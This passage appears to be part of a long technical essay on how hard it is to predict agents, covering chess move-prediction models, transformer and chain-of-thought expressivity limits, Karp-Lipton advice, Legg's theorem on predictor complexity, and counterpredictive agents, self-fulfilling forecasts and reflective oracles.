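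Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works for every possible distribution of situations and responses, but human behaviour is one particular distribution, and it may have regularities that make it much easier to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to define exactly what counts as human-like and show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy adds that a proof about real machine-learning systems would have to account for which patterns they tend to find first, since a system can do well on data that suits it even if it fails on other data.

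Guerzhoy's objection seems right. An agent that decrypts each message before acting on it is also hard to learn from examples, but that doesn't make shoppers hard to predict. The results for gambles and for Psych-101 show that programs can learn to predict people much better than chance in many experiments. They don't show that a program could learn everything people do, which is what van Rooij and colleagues had in mind, and the small models' poor scores on new experiments are a reason for caution about whether one could. But those scores could come from training on too few kinds of experiment, and the theorem doesn't rule out that more variety would help.

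## What do chess moves show about the cost of prediction?

Chess is a harder test of prediction than a choice between two gambles, because finding the best move can take a long search. Researchers can also give the same position to a person, an engine (a program that searches through continuations) and a neural network that outputs a move without searching. The hardness proof for chess doesn't apply to the ordinary board, so researchers need experiments to find out how hard prediction is there.

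### Predicting people

The usual measure of move prediction is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model predicts the move that was played. Maia-3, a family of networks from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), takes the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and gives a probability for each possible move. Monroe and colleagues trained it on blitz games (a few minutes per player for the whole game) played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. They sampled the games so that every skill level counted about equally.

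They tested it on 884,049 positions from 2022 that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compiled for *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). The set excludes opening moves, which are easy to memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

| Model | Parameters | Searches? | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | No | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | No | 56.6% |
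| Maia-3, small | 5 million | No | 55.4% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Maia (2020) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |

The small Maia-3 has about a seventieth as many parameters as Allie, the model that Zhang and colleagues built, and nearly matches it. Monroe and colleagues credit a design that treats each square as a separate unit and learns how squares relate through the ways pieces move. Without the earlier positions in the game, the small model's accuracy falls to 54.0 percent. Those positions contain information about the player, but they would be of little use for predicting an optimizer, since the best move hardly depends on how the position came about.

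Zhang and colleagues tested whether search makes a model better at predicting people. Their chess model, Allie, predicts a player's move, how long the player will think and who will win. One version uses these predictions to run a small search, averaging 50 simulated continuations per move, with more where it predicts a person would think for longer. Search raised Allie's accuracy at predicting moves only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, with the gains coming at ratings of 2300 and above. It improved Allie's play much more. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed like a 2528-rated player with search, and at best like a 2260-rated one without it.

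The predictor that needs the least computation uses only recent moves, not the board position. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) used n-gram models, which estimate how likely each move is from the moves that followed the same short sequence in past games. Its models use the last four moves, counting both players'. The first four moves of a game determine the whole position. Later on, the same four moves can occur in very different positions, and the model may predict an illegal move. Accuracy was lowest after each side had made about 25 moves.

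Zhong and colleagues trained seven such models on a desktop computer, one for each skill level, and used a game's earlier moves to choose which model to apply. They report a gain of up to 39.1 percent over a benchmark that takes the most confident answers from all seven models, counting a prediction as right if the move is among three guesses. With a single guess, the largest gain was 6.6 percent.

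### Strong players and search

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, measured accuracy at different ratings, using games with slower time limits than the blitz games Maia-3 was trained on.

| Player's rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, medium | Maia-3, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
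| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

Maia-3's accuracy rises with the players' rating, then drops at the very top. Perhaps the best players find moves through calculation that a network without search can't match. Or Maia-3 may have seen too few of their games, because all games rated above 2600 together counted for no more in training than a single 100-point band lower down.

Carlson's system, Matilda, adds search to Maia-3. It takes the 16 moves that the medium Maia-3 ranks as most likely, evaluates each with the engine Stockfish, and uses a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Carlson also compared the two systems on the average of −ln(q), the score used for Centaur. In a mix of blitz and slower games, Matilda's score was better than Maia-3's by less than 1 percent for ratings between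 2500 and 2800, about 4 percent for 2800–2900, 12 percent for 2900–3000 and 22 percent above 3000.

Matilda was also trained on more games by top players than Maia-3. To separate the effect of the extra games from that of Stockfish's evaluations, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same games, one with the evaluations and one without. The version without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5 percent. Adding them improved predictions by a further 2.3 percent for players rated 2800–2900 and 9.6 percent for those above 3000. This is evidence against a shortage of games as the main explanation, but doesn't rule that out, because the version without evaluations could only adjust the output of an unchanged Maia-3. A model trained from the start on many more top games might do better.

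Search alone predicts strong players' moves less accurately than Maia-3 does. In a sample of about 49,000 moves by players rated above 2800, always predicting the move Stockfish rated highest among the 16 candidates would have been right only about half the time. Maia-3 is right about 60 percent of the time at this level. Stockfish's evaluations improved the predictions most, by 41 percent, in the few positions where Maia-3's first choice was a serious mistake and the player found Stockfish's top move. The evaluations made the predictions slightly worse when players chose a different move.

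More search brought little benefit. Searching about 15 times as long made almost no difference for players rated between 2800 and 3000, and above 3000 it raised one version's improvement over Maia-3 from 18.0 to 19.9 percent. Carlson found that a simple formula could estimate in advance which positions were worth searching. Using it to allocate half of the computation kept 82 percent of the benefit.

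The results for players above 3000 come from only 105 people. Most of the raw data at that level came from chess programs or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, and Carlson removed both. Any undetected cheats would make an engine's evaluations look more useful for predicting people than they are. Results from Go suggest that cheating isn't the only reason enganalysis helps predict strong players. Search improved predictions of professionals' Go moves by about 1.8 percent in games from 2014 and 2015, before players could learn from superhuman programs, but made almost no difference for amateurs.

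### Predicting an engine without searching

A network can also learn to predict an engine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in about 530 million positions. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, and would have taken one copy of the program about 8,864 days, so much of the cost of prediction came before the first prediction. They then trained networks to reproduce the estimates. If Q(s, a) is a network's estimate for move a in position s, the predicted move is

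argmax_a Q(s, a), with a ranging over the legal moves

This takes one pass through the network for each legal move, typically 20 to 30. Another version picks a move directly from the position in a single pass. Neither version searches through sequences of future moves, and each pass takes the same amount of arithmetic however complicated the position is.

In tests with small networks, the move-by-move version matched Stockfish's choice 63.0 percent of the time and the single-pass version 56.7 percent, though the move-by-move version was also trained on far more data. Neither could reach 100 percent, because when Stockfish rated several moves equally, the researchers arbitrarily picked one as the right answer. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2299 in a tournament between programs, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish it learned from.

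Monroe and colleagues got better results with much less computation by imitating Leela Chess Zero, an engine that uses a neural network to guide its search. Leela's search visits promising moves more often, and their network, Leela-CF, learns to predict the share of visits each move gets. Choosing the move with the largest predicted share takes one pass through the network.

| Network | Passes per move | Operations per move | Elo |
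| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leela-CF, single pass | 1 | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
| Leela-CF, move by move | About 20 | 152 billion | 2466 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | About 20 | 427 billion | 2299 |

In the games used to train Leela-CF, Leela examined about 600 positions per move, using a network roughly half the size of Leela-CF. A single pass through Leela-CF therefore takes about 1/300 as much arithmetic as Leela's search. The paper doesn't report how often Leela-CF picks the same move as the search, but a version with only 4 million parameters did so 58.5 percent of the time. Here too, even the best possible predictor would score below 100 percent, because Leela's choices in training games are partly random and many positions have several good moves.

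These networks still don't reproduce everything that search adds. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network had a rating of 2292 when it chose moves in a single pass and 2858 when it guided a search of 400 simulations per move.

### Where the network and the search disagree

Some errors come from missing information. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues take only the current position as input, so they can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. They also have trouble finishing games that they are winning easily. The training data give every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, however many moves it takes, so the training doesn't favor the quickest one. In one game, a network passed over a checkmate in three moves and began one that took five. A network that keeps switching between winning plans may never complete any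 of them.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested one of Leela's networks on chess puzzles with one clearly winning move. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. In 87 percent of these, the solution involved a sacrifice, where the player gives up material for a later gain. In 68 percent, the network chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check.

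On the same puzzles, the search that Leela uses to produce training data put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the right move. The network therefore got these puzzles wrong even though it was trained to imitate a search that solves them.

The last layers favour safe moves, which is usually sensible but fails when the winning move looks reckless. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

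### Looking ahead in a single pass

A network that names a move in one pass may still do some searching internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of this in the same Leela network, using puzzles that it solves and that are hard to judge without considering future moves. They ran three tests:

- They changed a position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied the network's internal values for one square from the changed position into the original. The effect on the network's confidence in the right move was unusually large for the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply.
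- They cut a single connection that carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. This also had an unusually large effect.
- They trained a simple program to work out the player's next move from the network's internal values alone. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated this test, it was right up to 90 percent of the time.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later studied the same network and identified more of the components involved. Sandmann and colleagues also ran all three tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar but somewhat weaker results. The simple program was correct up to 79 percent of the time. So the network often computes the right continuation and then chooses something else.

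These tests show that a fast predictor can do part of the calculation it seems to skip. The researchers chose puzzles in which looking ahead matters, so the tests don't measure how often this happens in ordinary positions.

### Is stronger play harder to predict?

Stronger human players' moves are generally easier to predict. The large Maia-3 model correctly predicts about 52 percent of moves by players rated around 1000 and 61 percent by those rated between 2500 and 2800. Whether accuracy drops above 2800 depends on the predictor. With Stockfish's help, Matilda predicts 66 percent of blitz moves by players rated above 3000, compared with about 63 percent for those between 2500 and 2800.

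But predicting strong players as well as possible takes more computation. Going from the medium to the large Maia-3 adds only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for the weakest group in Carlson's comparison, but 2.4 points for players rated between 2500 and 2800. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weaker players are inconsistent, so even small models come close to the noise ceiling. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes more chess skill. Nobody has measured these ceilings directly, because the lookup tables that researchers used for gambles need many people to face the same choice, and most chess positions after the opening occur only once.

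The figures also don't show whether an engine is harder to predict than a person. Small networks choose the same move as Stockfish or Leela about 57 to 63 percent of the time, which is close to Maia-3's accuracy at predicting people's moves, but the studies used different positions, training data and networks. A fair comparison would require training the same network on both kinds of player and testing it on the same positions.

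## Must a language model that predicts an agent repeat the agent's search?

The chess networks output a move in one pass, without the search that the engine used to find it. Language models do something similar with text of every kind, giving a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens before it. A few tokens can record the result of a very long search. For example, a sentence giving the length of the shortest tour through 1,000 towns takes seconds to read, though finding the tour may have taken a computer days.

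In training, a model's score on a text is its loss, the sum of −log(q) over all the tokens, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Centaur was scored with the same measure. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, and halving a token's probability adds one bit.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In 2023 Yudkowsky used hashes to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. A hash function turns a piece of text, the plaintext, into a string that looks random. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable plaintext from a good hash. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. The writer chose each plaintext and then computed its hash, but a model reading the page in order has to work out the plaintext from the hash to predict it.

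For example, suppose each plaintext is 128 random bits, and each has a different 128-bit hash. Every predictor loses 128 bits on the hash. A predictor with unlimited computing power then loses nothing on the plaintext, because the hash determines it, but one that can learn nothing about the plaintext from the hash loses another 128 bits.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then a fast program can write a kind of text on which every fast next-token predictor's loss exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the text's length. The theorem covers any polynomial-time method of computing the probabilities, including private reasoning for a polynomial number of steps before each token. One-way functions exist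 exactly when pseudorandom generators do, so the result needs the same assumption as the example of the agent with the secret key.

The theorem and the hash example concern what near-perfect prediction would require. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument pointed out that a training target doesn't determine what a model learns. A model with limited computing power would do better to treat the plaintexts as random and use its capacity on text it can predict.

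### What one pass can compute

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in each layer all positions in the text simultaneously gather information from earlier positions. A longer text gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. So a model with 80 layers does at most 80 rounds of gathering before it outputs a token, whether the next word is "the" or the result of a long search.

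*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC0, if the numbers inside it have at most about log n digits for an input of n tokens. TC0 contains the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed depth and polynomially many gates, where each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote and can have any number of inputs. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output.

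All of TC0 is in P, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has proved that P is larger. If P is larger, a single pass can't solve every instance of a P-complete problem, such as finding the guests of the greedy agent who goes down a list of names. Then even an agent that follows a quick rule can be too hard to predict in one pass, because each invitation may depend on a long chain of earlier ones. P ≠ NP alone would rule out a one-pass predictor that is always right about an optimizer with a knapsack.

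These limits only apply once the input is large enough. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large it must be when the problem is to decide whether two places in a network are connected. A transformer with 32 layers can solve this for networks of up to 128 places, and one with 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. On these figures, every two extra layers double the size of network a model can handle. The calculation shows that suitable weights exist, though training may not produce them.

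Giving the model blank tokens to process before it answers lets it do more work in parallel but no more steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a slightly idealized transformer with polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Repeating some of its layers adds more power, because each repetition can use the results of the previous one.

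### Writing out the reasoning

A model can also get more rounds of computation by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed, for slightly idealized transformers, that how much this helps depends on the length of the chain.

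| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What the model can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little more than with none |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The last row means that a model with a long enough chain of thought can predict any agent that runs in polynomial time, if it knows the agent's program. In the proof, the model writes one token for each step of the program, so it repeats the agent's work and runs a full forward pass for every step.

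The chain might be shorter if the model uses each pass well, but there is a limit to how short it can be. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary procedure can reproduce what a transformer does with t written tokens on an input of length n in about (t + n)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some agents that run for T steps have no much faster predictor. To predict one of those agents on every input, a model must therefore write at least about √T tokens, provided the input is short compared with √T. For an agent that runs for a trillion steps, this is about a million tokens. Unlike the results about a single pass, this lower limit doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

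Unless P equals NP, a language model can't predict an agent that always finds the best solution to a knapsack problem by writing only a polynomial amount of text, but the agent can't find that solution in polynomial time either.

The results so far are about the worst case. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how often a model can be right on average without its chain of thought. In the main test, a model reads a list of instructions for rearranging five objects and names the final arrangement, out of 60 possible ones. On long random lists, a model limited to a fixed number of passes can't do noticeably better than guessing, unless shallow circuits are more powerful than most researchers believe. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after each instruction solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions. Erasing the written steps reduced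 their accuracy to chance. Models trained without written steps succeeded only on short lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones.

He and colleagues also proved a limit on predicting the chain itself. Suppose a reasoning model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and the best possible accuracy for a fixed number of passes is 30 percent. Then no predictor with that fixed number of passes can imitate the model's chains closely. For some set of chains, the probability that an imitated chain is in the set must differ from the probability that a real chain is by at least 0.6, on average over the questions. Otherwise, feeding the imitated chains to the model would produce more than 30 percent correct answers.

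Once the chain is finished, however, predicting the answer takes only one more pass, because the model itself produces the answer that way. A predictor that can read an agent's written reasoning therefore doesn't have to repeat it. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of several open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's sentences didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing them. With only the beginning of the chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. These problems have no known ceiling, so the drop may partly reflect how the models learned to use their chains.

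### When the first step needs look-ahead

A model can have enough layers to make a prediction and still fail to learn how. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed this in 2024 with a path-finding task. The model reads a shuffled list of links in a network where several separate paths lead out from a hub, along with the name of the place at the end of one path. It must then write out the route from the hub to that place.

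Only the first step is hard, because the model must work out which path leads to the destination. After that, each place has just one link leading onward. In ordinary training, the model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, so it can get every step after the first right by following one link at a time, and it never learns to trace a whole path. When it had to produce the route by itself, it guessed the first step, so with five paths it would be right about one time in five. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that models did learn the task if they wrote the route backwards. Every place on the path, including the destination, has only one link leading back towards the hub.

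*Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites this work among the evidence that some tokens are hard to learn through next-token training. An agent's choices can be among these tokens. In a story where a traveller turns left at the hub, the reason for the turn may appear only at the end of the path.

Choosing the right path means finding which of the hub's neighbours connects to the destination without going back through the hub. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats the TC0 results as evidence that a transformer of bounded depth can't decide such connections directly in general. But the networks in the 2024 experiments had well under the 128 places that 32 layers can handle in principle, and reversing the route was enough to fix the failure, so the training method caused it. Models that write out their reasoning can trace the path before they name the first step, as the models of He and colleagues did with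 their lists of instructions.

### Work done during training

A model's weights can store the results of computation done in training, as the chess networks' weights do. Suppose an agent's search takes 1,000 units of computation, a pass through a trained predictor takes 1 unit, and training the predictor takes 10 million. After about 10,000 predictions, the predictor has used less computation in total, including training, than the searches would have. After a billion predictions, the average is 1.01 units per prediction. The predictor can replace the search only if it is accurate on new problems.

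Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied the limits of such preparation in 1980. They considered fast procedures that receive *advice*, an extra string that can take any amount of work to prepare. The advice may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself, and its length must be polynomial in the input's length. A model's weights are advice in this sense. Karp and Lipton showed that if such advice could make an NP-complete problem easy, a series of apparently harder problems would also become easier than researchers believe.

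Their argument, in its modern form, relies on finding a solution one variable at a time. It starts from a claim of the form "for every x there is a y that passes a certain quick test". With good advice, a fast procedure could find such a y whenever one exists, so the claim would be equivalent to "there is an advice string such that, for every x, the procedure finds a y that passes". Any claim of this form could then be rewritten to start with "there is". Claims with more alternations, such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z", would shrink to two parts in the same way. Most researchers doubt that this is possible. If they are right, no network of polynomial size can predict an optimizer on every knapsack, however long it was trained.

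Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, applied this kind of limit to language models. Consider texts made of a logical formula followed by an assignment that makes it true, written as a string of 0s and 1s. Such a text is easy to check, but the probability that the assignment's first digit is 1 is above zero exactly when some satisfying assignment sets the first variable to 1. A model with accurate next-token probabilities would therefore be a one-question predictor for satisfiability. Lin and colleagues concluded that no amount of training data or computation solves this problem unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. The theorem of Mazor and colleagues also covers predictors with polynomial advice, and shows that the average loss can be high even on text that is quick to write.

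*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding the most probable complete sequence can be hard even when next-token probabilities are easy to compute. Suppose a model predicts that an agent will go north with probability 60 percent and then take one of five equally likely roads, or go south with probability 40 percent and then always take the same road. The most likely first step is north, but the most likely complete plan starts south, because it has a probability of 40 percent and each northern plan has only 12 percent. When plans are long, a predictor may have to run its own search through the model's probabilities to find the most likely one.

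### How long must a predictor's program be?

Even with unlimited time, a short program can't predict everything that slightly longer programs do. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s produced by programs. The complexity of a sequence, K(ω), is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor, K(p), is the length of the shortest program for the predictor. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

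K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof uses each predictor p to build a sequence that p always gets wrong, a method similar to the use of program G in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. A short program runs p on the sequence so far, outputs the opposite of p's prediction, and repeats. This program is only slightly longer than p, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so p's complexity must be at least about n. Legg also described a predictor close to this limit, with a complexity of about n plus a logarithmic term. The lower limit still holds if the measure of complexity also counts computation time.

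The theorem still allows some complex agents to have simple predictors. If an agent makes a million arbitrary choices and then packs A forever, a program that always predicts A will be right every time after the first million choices, although a program that reproduces all the agent's choices may have to be very long. But Legg proved that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor much simpler than the sequence can learn, however much of it the predictor has seen. A language model's weights normally make up most of its program, so their size limits how wide a range of agents it can learn to predict perfectly.

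### When a rough prediction is enough

Most of these results concern predictors that must always be right, but a language model can score well without always being right. For the four-item sack, a model that can identify only which packs fit can give each of the nine the same probability, for a loss of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the agent is an optimizer, working out its choice would eliminate this loss. If it is the softmax agent with β = 0.1, even a perfect predictor loses about 2.5 bits on average, so the full calculation would reduce the loss by only 0.7 bits. Noise in the agent's choices therefore reduces the benefit of repeating its calculations.

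The benefit is smaller still as a share of the loss on a whole document. Suppose a report of the optimizer's choice is 200 tokens long, and a model's loss on the tokens other than the choice totals 400 bits. Predicting the choice perfectly would reduce the total loss by less than 1 percent. A model with limited capacity might gain more by learning the report's usual wording.

But those few bits may be the only ones a user cares about. A model that spreads its probability evenly will be right about what the optimizer packs one time in nine. The usual wording is also easier to learn than the result of a search, so as models improve, hard choices like this one may make up a growing share of the avoidable loss. Training would then reward a model for learning some of the search, or a shortcut that gives the same answer. But a low average loss on ordinary text is only weak evidence that a model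 has learned either.

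## Can an agent be predicted when it reacts to the prediction?

Most of the agents discussed so far would choose the same option whether or not anyone predicted it. A counterpredictive agent finds out what someone predicts it will do and then does something else. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) argues that such an agent can be unpredictable in principle, even if the predictor knows everything relevant and keeps the prediction secret.

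Scriven assumes that the agent cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. He also assumes that the agent has all the predictor's information and time to work out what it implies before choosing. Suppose this information implies that the agent will turn left. The agent can reach the same conclusion, so it turns right. Therefore, either some of the information was false or it never implied anything about which way the agent would turn.

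Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the agent works it out for itself. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help either, since the agent can copy that step too. Scriven points out that a computer could easily be programmed to behave this way, and concludes that a system can follow exact laws without being predictable. But an agent with two options can prove only one of two opposite predictions wrong, and in general an agent can be sure of defying at most one fewer predictors than it has options.

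### Who has time to finish?

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. How much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose the predictor's calculation takes 1,000 steps, and the agent needs 10 more to do the opposite of the result. The agent then needs 1,010 steps. But a predictor that works by simulating the agent has to go through all 1,010, so 1,000 weren't enough. If the predictor gets more steps, the agent needs more too, so they never both have enough.

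The agent can't defy the prediction if only the predictor can finish its calculation, because the agent never learns what was predicted. If only the agent can finish, the predictor has to guess. So for every predictor there may be an agent it can't predict, and for every such agent a more powerful predictor that can. Scriven's argument needed a single agent that no predictor could predict, and Lewis and Richardson found no reason to believe that one exists.

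Scriven could instead suppose that the agent can calculate for as long as it needs to. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish, which would bring back the hidden premise. If that premise is false, both go on calculating forever. Lewis and Richardson accept that the limit on an agent's calculation could be as high as we like, but not that an agent could calculate endlessly.

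Their reply seems right about secret predictions. Program G in the diagonal proof also couldn't defy a predictor that needed more steps than G had. But more computing power doesn't help if the predictor has to tell the agent its prediction.

### A box with two lights

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction "green", the box flashes red, and if they enter "red", it flashes green. The box is a switch with two inputs and two outputs, so it needs no free will and almost no computing power. Anyone could build one, even in a world where exact laws determine everything.

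Even if the past and the laws of nature determine which light will flash, a predictor that knew both could not enter the right answer. This looks like a paradox, but Ismael explains that the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. To work out what the box will do, the predictor first has to work out what it will enter, and whatever it enters will be wrong.

A prediction hidden from the box avoids the problem. If the predictor enters "green" but writes "red" on a piece of paper, the written prediction is correct. A bystander who knows what the predictor will enter can also predict which light will flash. The box is very easy to predict for anyone who doesn't have to enter their own prediction.

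Ismael also argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that a perfect predictor can exist inside the world. The laws fix the future only given the complete state of the world. However many past events a predictor knows about, something it hasn't detected could still interfere. According to relativity, influences from distant places can reach the box after the predictor has made its prediction, and no signal could have told the predictor about them in time.

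For some questions, by contrast, giving an answer makes it true. If we ask a computer what it is about to display, any answer it displays will be correct, so it can choose freely.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

People often react to a forecast without wanting to prove it wrong. Suppose that fewer people vote when they expect a high turnout. If p is the published forecast and t is the actual turnout, suppose that

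t = 0.8 − 0.5p

and that 60 percent would vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecaster works this out and publishes 60 percent, only 50 percent will vote. If she publishes 50 percent, 55 percent will. To find a forecast that comes true, she has to set t equal to p. This gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p is about 0.533. If she publishes 53.3 percent, 53.3 percent will vote.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a theorem about fixed points to show when a correct public forecast exists. A fixed point is a value that a function leaves unchanged, and here it is a forecast that produces the outcome it predicts. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast. For example, turnout can't be lower than a forecast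 of 0 or higher than a forecast of 100 percent, so if it changes continuously as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, the two must be equal at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

The forecaster can't work out what to publish from the theorem alone. She also needs to know exactly how people will react, including how many will believe her, as Palacio-Vera points out. Suppose only half the voters believe the forecast, and the rest behave as if there were none. Turnout is then 0.7 − 0.25p, and the correct forecast is 56 percent. If she wrongly assumes that everyone will believe her and publishes 53.3 percent, about 56.7 percent will vote.

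She might instead find the right figure by trial and error, publishing each election's turnout as the forecast for the next. In the original example, the forecasts would be 60, 50, 55 and 52.5, each half as far from 53.3 as the one before. If the reaction were stronger, such as t = 1.2 − 1.5p, the correct forecast would be 48 percent. But starting from 50, the same method would give 45, 52.5 and then about 41, moving further from 48 each time. With many interacting quantities, even a forecaster who knows all the reactions may be unable to find the fixed point in reasonable time. In general, this problem is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium.

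There may also be several correct forecasts. Depositors who believe a forecast that everyone will withdraw their money from a bank will withdraw theirs, but a forecast that nobody will withdraw would also come true if they believed it. By choosing which forecast to publish, the forecaster partly chooses the outcome. Palacio-Vera shows that when people copy what they expect others to do and fully believe the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even if a correct private one doesn't.

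### When the reaction jumps

Scriven objected that voters' reactions may not be continuous. Suppose 52 percent of voters support a candidate, but some of them will vote for her opponent if she is forecast to win. If these voters are 4 percent of the electorate, she will get 48 percent after any forecast above 50 percent and 52 percent after any other, so no forecast of her share can come true. If only 1 percent would switch, a forecast of 51 percent would be correct.

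Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further limit in a model of an economy with uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

The box with two lights has no fixed point because predicting "red" leads to green and predicting "green" leads to red. Forecasting a probability can help. Scriven thought a counterpredictive agent could falsify probabilities too, by doing something 100 − r percent of the time when the forecast is r percent. But this rule makes a forecast of 50 percent true. To falsify every forecast, the agent needs a discontinuous rule, such as always turning left if the forecast probability of turning left is below 50 percent, and never turning left otherwise.

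Even an agent with such a rule has a consistent forecast if the predictor gives it only a yes-or-no answer and sometimes answers at random. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this idea to define reflective oracles. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?" The program may consult the same oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly q.

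Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether it will turn left with probability greater than 50 percent, and then turns left exactly when the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the agent would never turn left, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered no, the agent would always turn left, so that answer would be wrong too. The oracle may answer randomly only when the probability equals the threshold in the question. Answering yes half the time meets this condition, because the agent then turns left exactly half the time. If the threshold is 30 percent instead, the oracle answers yes 70 percent of the time, and the agent turns left the other 30 percent. A fixed-point theorem shows that the oracle can answer consistently about all programs at once.

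Randomizing makes it possible to give the agent's choice a correct probability, but not to foresee the choice. The solution also requires that the agent see only the oracle's answer, not the exact probability behind it, because an agent that knew the probability could act to make that wrong too.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect them. Predictions count as accurate here if a given set of tests can't distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities, a standard called outcome indistinguishability. The claim can therefore be true even if there are agents whose individual choices nobody can correctly announce in advance.

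### Players who try to predict each other

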